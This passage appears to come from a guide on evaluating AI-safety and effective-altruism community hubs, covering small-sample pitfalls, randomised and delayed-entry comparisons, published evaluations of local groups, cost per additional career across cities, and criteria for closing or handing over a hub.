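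With so few people, the difference could easily be luck. If the course had no effect and seven of the 40 were going to enter the field anyway, five or more of them would be in the accepted group about one time in five. The same percentages among 100 accepted and 100 rejected applicants would be much more convincing, so hubs in several cities should ask the same questions and combine their results.

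Accepted and rejected applicants are seldom quite alike. Organisers try to accept the best applicants, who were more likely to succeed anyway, and a rejection may discourage someone who would have carried on. Both effects would make the course look better than it was. Rejected applicants also have less reason to answer follow-up questions. One fellowship for people new to effective altruism tried to compare its fellows with the 30 best applicants it had turned down, but only 14 replied, and ten of those had done nothing similar in the meantime.

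Delayed entry allows a fairer comparison. A hub with 40 suitable applicants and 20 places can randomly assign half to start in March and half in September, then compare the two groups just before the second course begins. Kabakoo, a West African training programme outside both fields, similarly compares its learners with people it has screened but not yet taught. Six months is long enough to compare finished projects and fellowship applications, but not careers.

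Even small organisations can run randomised trials. *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes two such trials by Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work that benefits animals. One tested individual career advice and the other an online course of about nine weeks. Animal Advocacy Careers registered its plans in advance, but warned that problems with the method left the results inconclusive. One problem was that the two groups had different dropout rates, so those who answered at the end were no longer a random sample.

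### Evaluations of local groups and their funding

LEAN's 2017 survey of 98 groups, the broadest published evaluation of local groups, asked organisers how many people had changed their behaviour because of their group. The median group reported 30 newcomers at its events, five people who had become actively committed, three donation pledges and four career decisions. These would be good results for a group with ten members and almost no budget, but they are the organisers' own estimates. Given what the London group found when it questioned its members, a funder should probably discount them heavily.

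LEAN surveyed groups outside the core regions but did not publish their results separately. All but one of the groups that attracted the most newcomers were in "non-Anglo-American countries", a category that also includes Germany and the Netherlands. Few of these groups did well on other measures. LEAN guessed that they were reaching many new people but persuading few to stay, and that they might need different help, such as translated material.

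LEAN decided that a randomised trial of its support for groups was impractical because there were too few groups, they differed too much from one another, and organisers who were refused a website might build their own. A trial of salaries would be easier to run, because few volunteers who were refused a salary could fund themselves.

The London evaluation is the most careful study of a paid organiser, because the group made its predictions in advance and published them even when they turned out wrong. It estimated a cost of about $2,000 for each pledge or similar change, compared with roughly $1,000 at comparable organisations, and made no firm recommendation on paying organisers in other cities. One weakness is that it used the group's own earlier years, when effective altruism was smaller, to estimate what volunteers would have achieved.

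Less public evidence exists on Community Building Grants. An update from the Centre for Effective Altruism (2018) described the first grants, of $5,000 to $100,000, and the criteria for judging them. CEA planned to complete an impact review in the first half of 2019, postponed it twice, and by October had given it lower priority. It spent about $875,000 on the programme that year. A community member who searched CEA's public record in 2022 found no such review, and none seems to have appeared since. CEA has shared internal evaluations with its board and main funders, who may therefore know more than the public.

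The EA Forum post *Building the field of AI safety* cites a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in the field. Over 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the most important influences on their choice of path. This is good evidence that such projects matter to people who enter the field, but we can't calculate a success rate from it because the survey left out people who took part in a project and then went into other fields.

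No published evaluation seems to compare a hub outside North America and Western Europe with what would have happened without it. Participants in AI Safety Camp's online rounds could live anywhere, but the assessment does not group them by region. A funder of a hub in Lagos or Manila therefore has to rely on the hub's own records and on studies of other places.

### Comparing a hub with London or the Bay Area

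A fair comparison between cities would be based on what the next $60,000 would achieve in each, rather than on average results. London's organisations may have an excellent record, but the extra money might only enlarge a course that already accepts most good applicants. In a new city, it might fund the first local course, or it might fund an organiser who fails to recruit any students.

The evaluator would have to count the same outcome in both places over the same period. A figure of $2,000 for a pledge in London cannot be compared with $24,000 for a career elsewhere, and AI Safety Camp counted publications rather than jobs. The evaluator would also need a separate estimate of *a* for each place. Someone in London who fails to get onto one course can often join another, so fewer of the entrants there may be additional.

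If $60,000 in London helps four people enter the field, and 30% of them would not have done so otherwise, each additional career costs $50,000, compared with $24,000 in the example above. London would still be the better choice if its entrants did more than about twice as much good as the hub's. The patent studies suggest that working in a large cluster gives a much smaller advantage than that, though they did not cover AI safety.

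How long members take to enter the field also matters. In the discussion of the AI Safety Camp assessment, one participant discounted future research by 20% a year and calculated that a three-year delay would roughly halve the value of a person's work. Such a discount would count more heavily against hubs whose members need further training abroad than against a course in Berkeley with employers nearby.

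Some people would appear in both sets of results. If a student takes a course in Manila and then a fellowship in London, each programme may take credit for the student's whole career. An evaluator could credit each programme with half, or ask what would have happened if only one of them had existed. Someone who leaves the region still counts as a gain for the field, though not for the hub's resilience. The cost per career leaves out the value of a second centre, or of advice to a government that people in London cannot reach, so that value has to be judged separately.

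Funders could do the most convincing study with their own records, by comparing what later happened in cities where they narrowly approved a grant and cities where they narrowly refused one, as the study of Start-Up Chile did with companies. They could do the same for applications from London. This would need dozens of applications, so several funders would probably have to share their data.

### When to close or hand over

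A hub can look busy while it is failing. Newcomers may stop coming back while the chat group keeps growing, or members may take one introductory course after another without applying for anything. Another warning sign is an organiser who spends more time raising money for their own salary than working with participants.

Small numbers make it easy to close a good hub by mistake. Suppose a hub brings an average of one additional person a year into the field, and these entries are independent of each other. It has a 37% chance of bringing in nobody in a given year and a 14% chance of bringing in nobody over two years. One year without a new entrant is therefore weak evidence of failure, especially if participants are finishing projects and winning places on fellowships.

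The rules below suit a training hub with at least one paid organiser. The thresholds are judgement calls, and the hub and its funder should agree on them before the first salary payment.

| When | The hub should have | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | Three months' costs in the bank or in a signed grant | Take on nothing new and begin planning to close |
| After one year | A second person who has run a whole course or event | Renew the salary only to train a successor |
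| Every year | Something to offer that no other local organisation does better | Merge with the other organisation |
| After two years | Three people who have taken a step an outsider can verify and can explain how the hub helped | End the salary and let volunteers continue if they want to |

A hub that advises a government should replace the last test with another, such as whether officials have come back with their own questions. A hub meant to preserve capacity should lose its funding for that purpose if it could not survive the end of its main grant, however many of its members find jobs. The organiser should not apply the rules alone, because their salary depends on the result. An organiser from another hub could apply them in a day.

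Closing one programme is sometimes enough. *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* describes how Leaf, which helps teenagers explore ways of doing good, rigorously followed up its 2023 residential fellowship. The results were disappointing, so Leaf gave residential programmes lower priority and put more work into online courses.

If the whole hub has to close, it should do so while it can still pay its staff. It can finish the current course, tell participants where to go next and return unspent grants. Members should decide for themselves whether another group may have their contact details. The teaching material should go to a named person who is willing to answer questions, in case someone wants to start again. The organisers should also publish what they tried, what it cost and why they stopped.
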